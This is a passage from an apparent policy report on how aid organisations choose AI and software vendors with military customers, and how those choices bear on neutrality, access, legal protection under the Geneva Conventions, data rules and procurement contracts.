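| Office software | Open-source programs hosted by a small firm | Armies may use the same programs |
| Data platform for logistics | A system built in-house from open-source parts | Expensive, and slow to match DOTS |
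| Survey forms | A non-profit such as KoboToolbox | Its servers may belong to a commercial cloud company |
| Satellite images | Free images from the EU's Copernicus programme | Too coarse to show many individual houses |
| Satellite internet | No equally convenient alternative to Starlink | Ukraine's army relies on Starlink too |

Vendors without military or intelligence customers are hard to find, as two organisations' choices of replacement show. A French intelligence agency replaced Palantir with ChapsVision, so a charity that did the same would still share a vendor with the agency. The International Criminal Court replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, but in 2025 openDesk's developer agreed to supply the software to the company that runs the German armed forces' computers.

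Armies can use open-source software too, because anyone may download it and a licence that banned soldiers would not count as open source under the usual definition. But an organisation can still avoid having its data held by a company that earns money from military customers. Coppi thinks the best way to reduce risk is for aid organisations to develop their own systems from open-source software, with trusted outside help, but doubts that most can afford to do so soon. The UN computing centre's AI Hub already offers agencies hosting and a place to test models safely, but a small charity in Sudan has no such service.

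A vendor may also depend on another vendor. A start-up that has never sold anything to an army may send every question to OpenAI's model on Microsoft's cloud. An organisation that looked only at the start-up's customer list would miss the military links through OpenAI and Microsoft.

Refusing any tool whose supply chain includes a company with military customers would rule out most of the tools that aid workers use, including some that matter little to neutrality. An armed group in Myanmar is unlikely to worry that an aid organisation's payroll program is also sold to the Norwegian navy. It would have much more reason to object to a mapping company that sold images to the army fighting it and also knew where the aid organisation's clinics were.

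## Whether technology choices change trust, access and legal protection

An armed group's dislike of a vendor harms an aid organisation only if it changes what the group does. Critics of military-linked vendors usually assume it will. They argue that a commander or community will learn about the vendor, conclude that the organisation has taken a side, stop trusting it, and turn back or attack its convoys.

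### Testing the argument

Each step needs its own evidence.

| Step | What would show it |
|---|---|
| People learn about the vendor | Surveys asking residents and fighters which companies they connect with the organisation |
| They think the organisation has taken a side | Interviews about why they think so |
| They trust it less | Changes in their willingness to register or share information |
| They refuse or attack aid | Refusals that state a reason, and access records |

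If any step fails, so does the argument. Suppose that 40% of checkpoint commanders hear about the vendor, half of those think the organisation has taken a side, half of those trust it less, and a quarter of those turn its convoy back. The chance that any one commander refuses because of the vendor is:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 2.5%

If each decided independently, a convoy passing 20 such commanders would still have about a 40% chance of being refused at least once (1 − 0.975²⁰). In practice commanders follow orders, so their leadership could close all 20 checkpoints at once if it objected, or might close none if it didn't care.

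An aid organisation's choice of vendor may lead a commander to block aid. But a commander who already wants to stop aid may use the vendor as an excuse, and would find another excuse if the organisation switched vendors.

Access records can help show whether a vendor's military work affects an organisation's access only if researchers compare that organisation with others. Suppose checkpoints cleared 90% of an organisation's convoys before the press reported its vendor's military work and 70% afterwards, while the rate for other organisations fell from 88% to 75%. The organisation's rate fell by 20 percentage points, but 13 of those probably had nothing to do with the vendor, since the rate for other organisations fell by that much too. The vendor's military work might explain the remaining 7 points. No published study appears to have made such a comparison.

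### What is known about aid recipients

Surveys about AI in aid tend to cover people who work in the sector. Coppi cites one by the Centre for Humanitarian Action, in which 81% of respondents had ethical concerns about AI. Coppi also interviewed specialists from aid organisations, companies, universities and government. An earlier report for Access Now, *Mapping humanitarian tech* (Coppi, 2024), drew on more than 40 interviews, but Coppi acknowledges that it does not adequately reflect the voices of the people affected.

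In Lebanon, the charity Solidarités International runs a chatbot called SOLIS. *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities* reports that a significant proportion of users said they preferred it to human staff on certain topics, but gives no figures. Pierluigi, de France and Weiss, who wrote the paper, interpret this as trust in the organisation, though people may also find it easier to ask a machine an embarrassing question. The charity deliberately avoided generative AI, so users were choosing between messages that staff had written in advance and a conversation with staff. The finding also covers only users, and people who distrusted the chatbot were less likely to use it.

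Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh changed their behaviour after their registration data reached Myanmar, and some went into hiding. But they were reacting to a government they had fled, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people would react to the name of a software company.

Researchers could test this better by splitting a random sample of residents into two groups, telling one about the vendor's military work, and asking both whether they would register for aid. About 300 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in the share willing to register from 80% to 70%. But the test itself could frighten hungry families away from food. It would be safer to ask residents, without naming any company, who they think can see the information they give.

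### Yemen in 2019

The closest case involving an armed group is the dispute over WFP's biometric registration in Yemen. In *Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen*, Clausen and Martins (2021) report that the Houthis alleged WFP was not neutral and might be a front for intelligence operations. They argue that the controversy over WFP's partnership with Palantir gave the allegation credence. The timing is consistent with this argument, since WFP announced the partnership in February 2019 and Houthi leaders asked it to stop the registration in early April.

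But Clausen and Martins cite no Houthi statement about Palantir, and the Houthis gave other reasons at the time. Sources told El Yaakoubi and Barrington that the leaders made the request after realising that the new system bypassed their supervision. They wanted a local agency, the Social Welfare Fund, to run the registration. Mohammed Ali al-Houthi, a senior leader, called for an independent investigation because WFP received money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which led the coalition fighting the Houthis. WFP replied that it was independent whatever the source of its funding.

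WFP had registered more than 1.6 million people in government-held areas by mid-2021. It worked with Palantir throughout, so the partnership alone cannot explain why one side accepted registration and the other resisted. The partnership may have made no difference, or it may have worried only the side fighting allies of the United States.

The World Food Programme (2019) then suspended part of its food aid in Yemen, calling this a last resort. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that WFP scaled back its aid several times. Elizabeth Dickinson of the International Crisis Group said that civilians had been "on the losing end" both before and after the suspension, according to Devex's *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen*. The two sides reached a deal, but registration was still not running in Houthi areas eight months after the suspension began, according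 to Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen*.

The dispute is therefore good evidence that control of data can disrupt aid, but weak evidence that the choice of vendor can. Many other obstacles to aid at the time did not involve software. El Yaakoubi and Barrington report that bureaucracy on both sides could delay food and medicine for up to six months. In April 2019, checkpoints between government and Houthi territory stopped 160 trucks carrying food north.

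### Spying accusations since 2025

The Houthis have since gone much further. In September 2025, days after detaining at least 18 UN staff, they said legal immunity must not serve as a cover for espionage, according to The National's *Houthis accuse UN of using legal immunity to shield spies* (2025). By 4 January 2026 they held at least 69 UN staff, all Yemeni, and dozens of Yemeni charity workers. Human Rights Watch's *Houthi detentions halting aid in crisis hit Yemen* (2026) calls the spying accusations against many of them baseless.

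Later that month the UN said the Houthis had entered at least six of its empty offices in Sana'a and removed telecommunications equipment (Le Poidevin, *UN says Houthi seizure of telecom gear threatens Yemen aid*, 2026). In August the Houthis sent at least six detainees to a special prosecutor, including a UN employee and three people who had worked with charities, according to Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026). Mohammad Al-Shami, who worked on human rights for the UN, died after more than two years in custody, according to Ali Ahmad's *How Houthi detentions are choking Yemen’s humanitarian lifeline* (2026).

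The seizures suggest that the Houthis care about the UN's technology, whether they fear it, want to search it or want to use it. But no detention is publicly known to have resulted from an organisation's choice of AI vendor. *Yemen: Houthis Should Free UN, Civil Society Staff* describes a media campaign that accused aid organisations of "conspiring" against the country through their projects, and notes that Amnesty International has documented scores of cases since 2015 in which the Houthis used spying charges to persecute political opponents and others. The Houthis would therefore probably have brought such charges whatever software the UN used, though a prosecutor could cite a vendor's military work to make a weak case sound stronger.

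### What the Geneva Conventions protect

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 allow an impartial humanitarian body, such as the ICRC, to offer its services to both sides, even in a civil war. Two Additional Protocols followed in 1977. The first, on wars between states, requires the parties to respect and protect relief staff. The second, on civil wars, has only a brief provision on relief. The United States, Israel and Myanmar have ratified neither, but the ICRC considers the duty to respect and protect relief staff to be customary law, binding on every party in both kinds of war.

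Relief staff also have the same general protection as civilians. Hospitals have additional protection, which ICRC's *Attacks on the medical mission* (2026) discusses.

| Who or what | What ends protection from attack |
|---|---|
| Relief worker | Taking a direct part in hostilities, for as long as that lasts |
| Warehouse, truck or server | Contributing effectively to military action, if destroying it would also give a definite military advantage |
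| Hospital | Use for acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian function, normally only after an ignored warning |

The treaty provisions on relief require the relief to be humanitarian and impartial, but they don't require the organisation providing it to be neutral. Its staff therefore remain protected from attack even if it loses its reputation for neutrality.

Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, a person takes a direct part in hostilities only if their act is likely to cause sufficiently serious harm, causes it directly, and is meant to help one party against another. A worker in an ordinary weapons factory does not usually meet this test, so an aid worker who plans truck routes with software from a military supplier does not meet it either.

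How staff use a tool can matter more than who made it. ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025) warns that civilians who collect and share information of military value can cause confusion about who is a civilian. Coppi's 2024 report describes Hala Systems, a company whose system warned Syrians of approaching airstrikes. Reporting an aircraft so that families can reach a shelter protects civilians, but reporting it to a missile crew so that they can shoot it down could count as direct participation in hostilities.

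Technology can also affect an organisation's legal permission to work. Under Additional Protocol I, relief staff need the approval of the party whose territory they work in and must take account of its security requirements. The party can end the mission of a worker who ignores those requirements. On these grounds, an authority might object to an unapproved satellite link or a register stored on a foreign server. It could then send the worker home, but the breach would not give it a right to attack her.

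### Access Now's argument about military-linked vendors

Coppi argued in 2024 that the same servers and services increasingly handle both humanitarian and military data. Coppi warned that aid organisations could therefore lose their neutrality and, "in some extreme cases", their protection under international humanitarian law. They could also become collateral damage because of their association with legitimate military targets.

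The warning about collateral damage is sound. If an army runs its targeting software in a data centre that also stores an aid organisation's food register, the building may become a lawful target. An attack on it could destroy the register, even though the organisation keeps its protected status. The attacker must take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, but lawyers disagree about whether the loss of data alone counts as damage to a civilian object.

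The claim about legal protection is too broad if it means that an aid organisation can lose its protection by sharing a vendor with an army. It would lose protection only if its own staff took a direct part in the fighting or its own equipment became useful to an army. It could come closer to this by running a joint system with a military company, for example a system that passes field reports straight to commanders.

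Perception is harder to assess. Pierluigi and colleagues cite reports that during the American strikes on Iran in spring 2026, about twenty analysts used Palantir's Maven system, which included Anthropic's Claude, to produce up to 5,000 target recommendations a day. An Iranian officer who learned that an aid organisation's assistant used Claude might well be suspicious. The suspicion would not change the organisation's legal status, but it could get a worker arrested. Pierluigi and colleagues still don't think a tool's military connection should automatically rule it out.

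In Yemen, UN staff were imprisoned despite their immunity. Immunity gives the UN grounds to demand their release, and courts can try deliberate attacks on relief workers as war crimes, but neither helps a worker on the day of the arrest. For an organisation's security staff, what the local commander believes about the organisation can matter more than its legal status.

### Digital independence, donors and host authorities

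Supporters of digital independence argue that people cannot trust an aid organisation if a distant company controls its systems. Coppi writes that aid organisations used to hold people's trust and are becoming "mediators of trust" between communities and technology companies. For example, a mother who registers for food relies on the organisation's promise about a company she has never heard of. The organisation may be unable to keep that promise if it cannot inspect the company's systems. This argument does not depend on whether armed groups notice the vendor.

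Digital independence also has drawbacks, as Coppi recognises in a 2024 report. If UN agencies moved their data to the UN's own cloud, governments would find it harder to interfere, but outsiders would lose the limited oversight provided by data protection laws that bind commercial hosts. An agency that controlled everything could also hide its mistakes more easily.

Others argue that money and permission to work matter far more than software. USAID, the US government's aid agency, provided more than 40% of the UN refugee agency's $4.8 billion in donor funding in 2024, according to Swissinfo. Coppi reports that five donors (the US, the EU's institutions, Germany, Britain and Japan) provided 57% of international humanitarian assistance in 2021. An agency could replace all its software and still have to explain this funding to an armed group that regards those governments as enemies.

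Host authorities can decide whether aid moves. They issue visas, approve routes and can demand control of the register of aid recipients, as the Houthis did. The public record from Yemen supports this view better than it supports the argument about vendors, since a Houthi leader openly objected to WFP's funding and data control.

A technology vendor can add risks that donor funding does not. A donor government normally receives reports and financial accounts, while a cloud host may hold the names and locations of everyone an organisation helps. Many armed groups have tolerated Western funding for decades, but an organisation's new link to a military supplier could still worry them.

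### Good aid that is not neutral

Hugo Slim, a former head of policy at the ICRC, argued in a 2020 article for The New Humanitarian that people do not have to be neutral to be good humanitarians. He has since written about "humanitarian resistance", meaning relief by people who openly oppose an unjust enemy or regime. The treaties do not mention neutrality, which supports his view.

A vendor's military customers are a smaller problem for a group that openly takes sides. Ukrainian volunteers who want Russia to leave have no neutrality to lose by using the same software as Ukraine's army. They still have to give aid impartially and protect people's data. They may need to protect that data even more carefully, because Russia already has a reason to look for the volunteers.

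Slim's argument is less useful when food has to cross a front line. An organisation that supports one army will probably need other organisations to reach people behind the opposing army. Partisan and neutral organisations can divide the work only if commanders can tell them apart, which becomes a little harder if both use the same logistics platform.

### The cost of refusing AI

Jeannie Annan, the International Rescue Committee's head of research and innovation, argues that the risks of AI are not a reason to avoid it. In November 2024, she warned against leaving behind the people the organisation serves, according to The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024). She made the case more strongly in October in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (Annan, 2026), citing falling aid budgets.

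Annan's best example concerns both impartiality and cost. The International Rescue Committee is developing a tool that uses satellite images to find children missing from census records, so that health workers can vaccinate them. Annan estimates it could find 10% to 20% more children and cut the cost per child by 25%. If a programme now vaccinates 300,000 children, the same budget would pay for 400,000 at the lower cost, but the tool would find only 330,000 to 360,000. Most of the additional children would be ones the old method had missed. These are projections, and Annan expected the first pilots, in Somalia, in the following quarter.

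Another example is aprendIA, an AI mentor that reaches teachers through WhatsApp. Annan expects it to reach 6.9 million children in Nigeria by 2028 at an estimated $0.20 each, though reaching children does not guarantee that they will learn.

Annan reports that the share of the Signpost assistant's answers that met its standards rose from 52% to 77% over a six-month test, which was still too low to let it answer people on its own.

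Mukesh Kapila, a former head of the UN in Sudan, had already argued in June that AI can replace little of what the cuts have removed. Kapila (2026), in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid*, estimates that about 40% of humanitarian effort is logistics and administration, and cites efficiency gains from AI of about 25% in some industries. Multiplying the two gives:

0.40 × 0.25 = 10% of human effort

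Suppose an organisation loses a quarter of its staff and can do only 75% of its former work. If AI takes over a tenth of the effort, the remaining staff can do 75 / 0.9, or about 83%, which makes up for about a third of the lost work. AI would not replace any of the lost food or medicine, which Kapila considers the largest part of the cuts.

Kapila's estimate is rough and covers only the work that AI can take over from staff. It leaves out gains from sending aid to the right people, such as the children missing from the census. But Kapila, like Haas, doubts that a model trained on past responses would choose recipients fairly. The cuts have also hit the food and health monitoring systems that provide much of the training data.

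Kapila describes two refugees in a Rohingya camp. A chatbot passed the case of one, a woman named Razia, to a person, and she was back on the food register within a day. The other, an elderly man named Azmat, lost his aid because he could not update his biometrics, and he could not reach anyone who could help. Annan agrees that people in a crisis have the least power to refuse a technology or contest its mistakes. The same people would suffer much of the harm if aid organisations refused useful tools.

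A simple calculation can weigh these costs against the risk of losing access. Suppose an organisation serves 100,000 people, half on each side of a front line. An AI tool would let it reach 10% more on both sides, but there is a chance (p) that the eastern authorities will expel it because of the vendor. The average number of people it would reach is:

110,000 × (1 − p/2)

This is higher than 100,000 as long as p is below about 18%. Nobody has the evidence to estimate p well. The average also doesn't show that, after an expulsion, the organisation would serve 55,000 people in the west and none in the east. An organisation that values impartiality should therefore accept much less than an 18% risk. It might reduce the risk by using the tool only for work that the eastern authorities are unlikely to object to, such as forecasting how many vaccine doses each clinic will need.

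## Rules aid organisations have set for data, AI and purchasing

An aid organisation can settle some of these trade-offs in advance by setting rules about what data staff may enter into a tool and which vendors it will pay. Aid organisations have written many rules about data but far fewer about vendors, and only some of the newest rules address vendors that could make an organisation look partisan.

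### The four main instruments

The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), a forum where UN agencies, the Red Cross and charities coordinate their work, issues the widest-reaching guidance. The latest edition is *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023). OCHA has its own guidelines, and the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Revised OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines*, a notice from OCHA's data team, lists the changes in the newest version. Marelli's *Handbook on data protection in humanitarian action* (2024), now in its third edition, sets out the ICRC's advice on personal data. The ICRC also adopted an AI policy in 2024 and published a Persian edition, *ایجاد رویکردی بشردوستانه و مسئولانه*, in 2025.

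| Instrument | Latest edition | Whom it binds | Place of neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IASC guidance | April 2023 | Nobody, though it addresses the whole aid sector | Appears under the principle of fairness |
| OCHA guidelines | January 2025 | OCHA | Follow the IASC's principles |
| Data protection handbook | 2024 | Nobody, though it recommends minimum standards | Starts from human dignity |
| ICRC AI policy | 2024 | The ICRC's staff, including in partnerships | Has a rule on choosing suppliers |

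Under the IASC guidance, organisations should define why they need data, collect only what that purpose requires, restrict access and set a date for deletion. Early in an emergency, they should also agree on an information-sharing protocol that sets out how sensitive each type of data is and who may receive it. The guidance links neutrality to data in one sentence, which states that fair data management helps organisations deliver aid neutrally and impartially. Its definition of sensitive data is more useful because it includes data whose release could damage "public perceptions" of an organisation. By that definition, a list of the commanders an organisation talks to is sensitive even if it names no aid recipients.

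The IASC says its principles "do not represent a compliance standard" and that laws and an organisation's own policies override them. Its guidance also excludes back-office data, including data on supply chains and logistics. Much of the data in WFP's Palantir system may therefore fall outside the guidance, although delivery figures can reveal how many people live in a village. The limits of this exclusion are unclear, because the guidance covers data on which organisation is doing what and where.

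The IASC planned to update the guidance every two years, but the Centre for Humanitarian Data lists no edition after April 2023. Work on that edition began in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

OCHA's guidelines set a minimum standard for the operational data OCHA manages and for data that others manage in activities OCHA coordinates, such as joint needs surveys. The 2025 revision aligns the guidelines with the UN Secretariat's 2024 privacy policy.

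The handbook covers personal data in more detail. It asks organisations to assess the risks to people before using a system, and to have a person take the final decision whenever an AI output could exclude someone from aid. Marelli writes that data protection principles should never hamper essential humanitarian work. That flexibility is sensible in an emergency, but a manager in a hurry could use it as an excuse to neglect data protection. Marelli acknowledges that protecting individuals' data may not be enough in a war, because armed groups often threaten a whole village at once.

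The ICRC's AI policy applies to all AI tools, from chatbots to forecasting models. It bans some uses, such as scoring people by their social behaviour or building a face-recognition database from images gathered indiscriminately online. It also bars AI suppliers that take a direct part in activities contributing to armed conflict, or have close links to the military activities of a warring party. Promoting political interests or values that conflict with the ICRC's mission and ethics can also disqualify a supplier.

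### One chatbot under each set of rules

Suppose a charity wants to offer a WhatsApp chatbot to 20,000 people who have fled to a town that two armies claim. People could ask it where to find a clinic or how to register for food. An American company would run the model and store the conversations in its cloud.

Under the IASC guidance, the charity would first write down the chatbot's purpose. Giving someone directions to a clinic doesn't require their name, so the chatbot shouldn't ask for it. The charity would involve some of the displaced people in the design and decide when to delete the conversations. It would also check the local information-sharing protocol, which might treat the location of a clinic as public on one side of the front line and as sensitive on the other. None of these steps would normally exclude the vendor.

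OCHA's guidelines would apply only if the chatbot became part of something OCHA runs or coordinates. For example, if the charity sent weekly totals of the questions it received to a joint needs survey, the guidelines would cover those totals.

Under the handbook, consent would be a weak basis for storing the conversations, because a mother looking for a doctor can't freely refuse to share her question. The charity might rely on her vital interests instead, but improving the vendor's model does not protect her life. Unless the charity had another legal basis for training, its contract would have to forbid the vendor from training on her messages. If the chatbot also told people whether they qualified for food, a staff member who could overrule it would have to make each decision that could leave someone out.

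The ICRC's policy would not bind the charity. If the ICRC proposed the chatbot, its staff would rate the risk, test the system before release and explain to users how it worked. Where possible, they would also offer an alternative to people who did not want to use AI. Then they would have to check the vendor. An American company that supplies the US armed forces could fail that check if the United States were fighting in the area, even if the chatbot met every data rule and the company stored no messages.

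### Conflicts the ICRC policy leaves open

Devidal, who helped write the policy, describes opposite pressures on staff. It can seem irresponsible to refuse AI when so many people's needs are unmet, or to use it when so many risks are unresolved. When the ICRC began to map its own uses of AI, it found that the technology was already part of its logistics and information management. Some colleagues wanted to move faster, while others wanted to opt out.

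Under the policy, the organisation should start with a humanitarian problem and use AI only if AI is likely to help and the organisation can control the risks. This rules out a chatbot that nobody needs, however impressive it is. The policy is less helpful when a tool would clearly save lives but comes from a company that supplies an army, because it doesn't set out whether humanity or neutrality takes priority. Pictet's commentary treats neutrality as a means to humanitarian ends, which would favour an exception, but the supplier rule reads more like a ban.

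A strict interpretation of what counts as a close link to military activities could exclude all the main American AI providers, while a loose one might exclude only companies that build targeting software. Whether a vendor has such a link could also depend on the country. A vendor whose home government is fighting in Yemen may have no connection to the war in Myanmar, but an organisation that works in both countries will often buy one licence for all its offices.

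Devidal suggests that an organisation that cannot explain when, why and how it uses AI should probably not use it, but also describes most commercial systems as "black boxes". An organisation using such a system could still explain how its staff use the answers, but would find it harder to tell a displaced person why the model produced a particular answer.

Devidal also warns that the savings from AI can look larger than they are, because organisations forget the cost of experts, computing power, training and checks. Under the policy, implementation depends on the ICRC's operational and financial capacity. When budgets fall, the promised savings may become more attractive while the ICRC finds it harder to pay for the checks. Devidal says aid organisations urgently need to improve how they vet suppliers, which suggests that the ICRC adopted its supplier rule before it had fully adequate means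 of applying it.

A proposed resolution would apply a similar approach to all digital technology and the whole Red Cross and Red Crescent movement. *Humanitarian accountability of technology* (2025), written by the ICRC and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) with five national societies, sets out draft elements for consultation. The draft would have the movement take "all feasible measures" to stop people from using its choice of vendor to challenge its neutrality. It covers "possible perceived association" with companies close to a warring party, so a vendor could be a problem even if it had never misused data.

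The draft's wording is softer than the ICRC's ban on certain AI suppliers. This may be realistic, because the 191 national societies have very different budgets and some have few vendors to choose from. But a society that prefers its present vendor could easily use the word "feasible" to justify keeping it. The draft recommends that societies buy from more providers and examine each company's role in political or conflict-related disputes.

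### Buying software that keeps changing

An organisation that finds an acceptable vendor may still not be able to keep the product it approved. Traditional purchasing, in which staff write a specification, compare prices, test a sample and sign a contract, works well for a water pump because the pump delivered next month will be much the same as the one they tested. A cloud chatbot may have a new model by then, and its vendor may have a new owner or a new military customer.

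Suppose there is a 5% chance each month of a change that would have altered the decision to buy. The chance that no such change occurs during a three-year contract is:

0.95³⁶ = 16%

If staff check a product only when they sign the contract, it will probably no longer deserve their approval by the time the contract ends. Checking every three months should reveal most disqualifying changes within a few months.

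Coppi argues that buying rules that focus on price and treat software as a fixed asset cannot keep up with this pace. Coppi also finds that purchasing has become more burdensome without becoming smarter or safer. Longer forms don't help if staff fill them in only once. The ICRC's policy partly accounts for this problem. It distinguishes minor additions, such as a support chatbot in an existing program, from changes that alter what the product is, such as a search function in which AI replaces text matching. A fundamental change may require a new assessment. This rule is sound, but it works only if someone notices the change.

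Coppi proposes that organisations treat purchasing as a continuing task for several departments, including IT, security, legal and protection staff, and keep scanning for changes around the product. The proposal borrows the idea of "zero trust" from computer security, in which a system keeps checking users and devices that it has already admitted. For the invented chatbot, a contract along these lines might look like this:

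| Element | What the contract would require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous review | Staff retest answers and recheck the vendor's suppliers on a schedule | It takes time that small teams lack |
| Notice of changes | The vendor gives 30 days' warning before it changes the model, cloud host or suppliers | The vendor may get no warning from its own suppliers |
| Audit rights | An independent auditor may inspect logs, settings and the list of suppliers | Large cloud companies are reluctant to admit one customer's auditor |
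| Shared responsibility | Each side knows what it must fix and pay for if an answer causes harm | Vendors resist open-ended liability |

A duty to give notice would have helped in the case of Tessa, the eating-disorders chatbot, because the association's leaders said they would have refused the upgrade. For an organisation in a war, notice should cover business changes as well as technical ones. A supplier's new contract with an army may not change the chatbot's answers, but it could change how a commander regards the organisation. Notice is also of little use without a right to refuse the change or leave without a penalty. Urgent security repairs need an exception, since a 30-day wait would leave a known weakness open to attackers.

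Audit rights let an organisation check a vendor's claims. An auditor could check whether conversations were deleted from the server by the promised date, or look for undisclosed subcontractors. An audit would be much less useful for detecting secret government demands for the data, since the law might forbid the vendor to disclose them.

An aid organisation and its vendor should specify what each is responsible for. According to Coppi, it remains unclear who was responsible for Tessa's harmful answers. A contract could make the vendor responsible for undisclosed changes and the aid organisation for mistakes in the articles it supplied. It should not allow the aid organisation to tell an injured person to complain to the vendor. Under the ICRC's policy, the ICRC or its staff always remain responsible for decisions they make with the help of AI.

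Continuous review could easily take too much staff time. If an organisation used 50 tools, each changed once a month, and every review took two days, the reviews would take 1,200 working days a year, or more than five full-time jobs. Limiting full reviews to the five tools that handle the most sensitive data would cut this to 120 days. The organisation could check the rest quickly and look more closely if, for example, a mapping tool began to record staff locations.

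A small charity on a free licence has little power to demand any of these terms and would do better negotiating alongside other organisations. The ICRC and IFRC draft recommends a joint approach to buying technology across the movement, which could let a national society with no lawyers of its own use terms that a larger one had negotiated. Joint buying could also increase dependence on a shared vendor, because one dispute would affect every society that had signed.

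Besides the 70 interviews and two workshops, Coppi drew on several months of desk research and private feedback sessions. Readers usually cannot tell which interviewee held which view. The German foreign office, a major aid donor, funded the work, and Access Now campaigns for digital rights, so neither is disinterested. Coppi presents the framework as a foundation, not a checklist or a complete solution, and does not assess whether particular AI tools are useful or lawful. Interviews are a good way to learn why current purchasing fails, but researchers would have to follow organisations that use the new contracts to find out whether they work better.

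### Commitments by states and companies

Aid organisations' own rules cannot bind the armies and companies around them. In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes the states party to the Geneva Conventions, adopted a resolution on protecting civilians from the harm that digital operations can cause in war. Government support gives the resolution political weight, but it is not a treaty and creates no new crime. It concerns what warring parties do to other people's systems, not how aid organisations choose vendors.

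A red cross on a hospital roof shows pilots that the building has legal protection, but a hacker attacking the hospital's server can't see it. The digital emblem project would let the hospital attach a digital mark to its server or data to identify them as protected. An attacker's software could check for the mark before doing any damage, and a cryptographic signature could help it detect a forgery. In their December 2025 draft, the ICRC and IFRC welcomed concrete progress on the technology and described continuing work at international standards bodies.

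The emblem would signal existing legal protection but would not physically stop an attack, and it could help an attacker find hospitals. Only those already entitled to display the red cross, red crescent or red crystal, such as medical services and parts of the movement, could use it. An ordinary charity could not put it on a chatbot. The emblem would not make a vendor neutral either, because a server that carried it could still belong to a company with military customers.

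For companies, the main standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should identify and deal with harm linked to their business. UN experts recommend "heightened" checks in conflict zones, where a company should also examine how its products affect the conflict. A cloud company that sells storage to an army would have to consider what the army might store there and who could get hurt.

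The principles are not legally binding, and a company can follow them without being neutral. Selling software that warns a city's air defences of incoming missiles might protect civilians and raise few human rights objections, but the army firing the missiles would still regard the seller as an enemy supplier. A good human rights assessment therefore does not prove to an aid organisation that both sides will accept a vendor.

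### Compliance and enforcement

The evidence that organisations have adopted data rules is stronger than the evidence that they follow them. In 2023 the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Revised IASC Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* reported that OCHA and its partners had used the guidance in at least 20 crises. The Centre now counts 21 countries with a humanitarian response plan where aid workers have adopted at least one of the recommended actions. The two counts may use different definitions, but they don't suggest that adoption has grown rapidly.

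The most commonly adopted action is an information-sharing protocol. A country counts as having adopted one as soon as the protocol exists, even if organisations don't follow it. A stronger test would be to check how many of 100 randomly chosen data transfers followed the protocol. The IASC acknowledges that practice is often inconsistent, both within and between crises. It lists shortages of time and technical skill, differences between headquarters and field offices, and a lack of ways to hold organisations to account.

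Rules for AI are less widespread, and fewer than a quarter of the aid workers in the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's latest survey reported a formal AI policy. Coppi found that most of the organisations studied seemed unsure how to regulate their staff's use of AI tools. Some blocked certain tools or allowed only approved ones, but the most common response was a general policy with training. There appear to be no public figures on how often any of these rules has led an organisation to reject a vendor over neutrality.

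| Rules | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|
| IASC guidance | Coordination bodies in each country can monitor and encourage, but not punish |
| OCHA guidelines | OCHA's managers and the UN's internal auditors |
| ICRC data protection rules | The ICRC's Data Protection Commission, which receives complaints through its data protection office |
| ICRC AI policy | The ICRC's Digital Governance Board |
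| National data protection law | Regulators and courts, where the organisation has no immunity |

Aid organisations mostly enforce these rules themselves, and managers may disregard their own auditors' findings, as WFP's renewal of its Palantir contract suggests. Outside regulators can fine an ordinary charity for mishandling data, but they generally can't fine a UN agency because it has immunity.

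The ICRC's complaints route covers breaches of its data protection rules. A woman whose medical record leaked could file a complaint, but a village elder who objected that the ICRC's AI vendor also supplied an army might have no grounds for one. The AI policy provides for complaints and remedies for people affected by AI systems, but only where relevant and possible.

Donors could enforce rules by refusing to pay for tools that break them. That might work well for basic security, such as encrypting a register. If a donor government also decided which vendors were neutral enough, it would weaken the aid organisation's independence and probably favour its own country's companies.

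The draft Red Cross resolution suggests an advisory group and a monitoring mechanism that would report to the Council of Delegates, the movement's assembly. It also recommends continuous reporting on how the movement buys and uses technology, with public reports when relevant. These reports could show how often societies reject vendors and what happens when they keep one that others have rejected. The monitoring would not cover UN agencies or charities outside the movement.

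## Running AI with less dependence on a vendor

An aid organisation that cannot get the terms it wants from a vendor may be able to run its AI tools somewhere else. In order of increasing control, it can keep a commercial model under a strict contract, use a host it trusts, run an open-weight model on its own servers, or run a small model offline on a phone. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, anyone can download. The organisation can also mix these options, for example by writing job adverts with a commercial chatbot and keeping notes of talks with armed groups on its own server.

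### The SolarWinds hack and digital sovereignty

Part of the case for less dependence comes from a cyberattack that did not involve AI. For most of 2020, hackers spied on American government agencies and companies through Orion, a SolarWinds program that helps organisations manage their computers. They hid malicious code in Orion's updates, which opened a back door on customers' systems through which the hackers could add more spying tools. The hack affected at least six of the fourteen EU bodies that used Orion. The United States blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

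Marelli notes that the ICRC would not normally open an office in or near a military base, because an attack on the base could hit the office, and that humanitarian vehicles keep a safe distance from military convoys. An organisation that relies on the same software as a powerful state's agencies takes a similar risk online, Marelli argues, because hackers who attack those agencies through the supplier may also get into the organisation's files. Marelli calls this "cyber crossfire", and it can happen even if everybody still regards the organisation as neutral. Marelli concedes that it may be "stretching things" to say that a shared supplier calls neutrality into question.

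For Marelli, digital sovereignty means managing such dependencies deliberately. An organisation can use open-source software, prefer open standards that let it change suppliers, and buy from more than one company. In 2022 Marelli saw no alternative supplier that could provide everything an aid organisation needs, from chips to networks.

The hack is weaker evidence for self-hosting than it may seem. It mainly hit computers that customers ran themselves, so an aid organisation that used Orion to manage its own server would have been exposed. Leaving a large cloud company protects an organisation from attacks on that company but not from attacks on its other suppliers. Large companies may also have better security, which Marelli accepts as a reason to stay with them.

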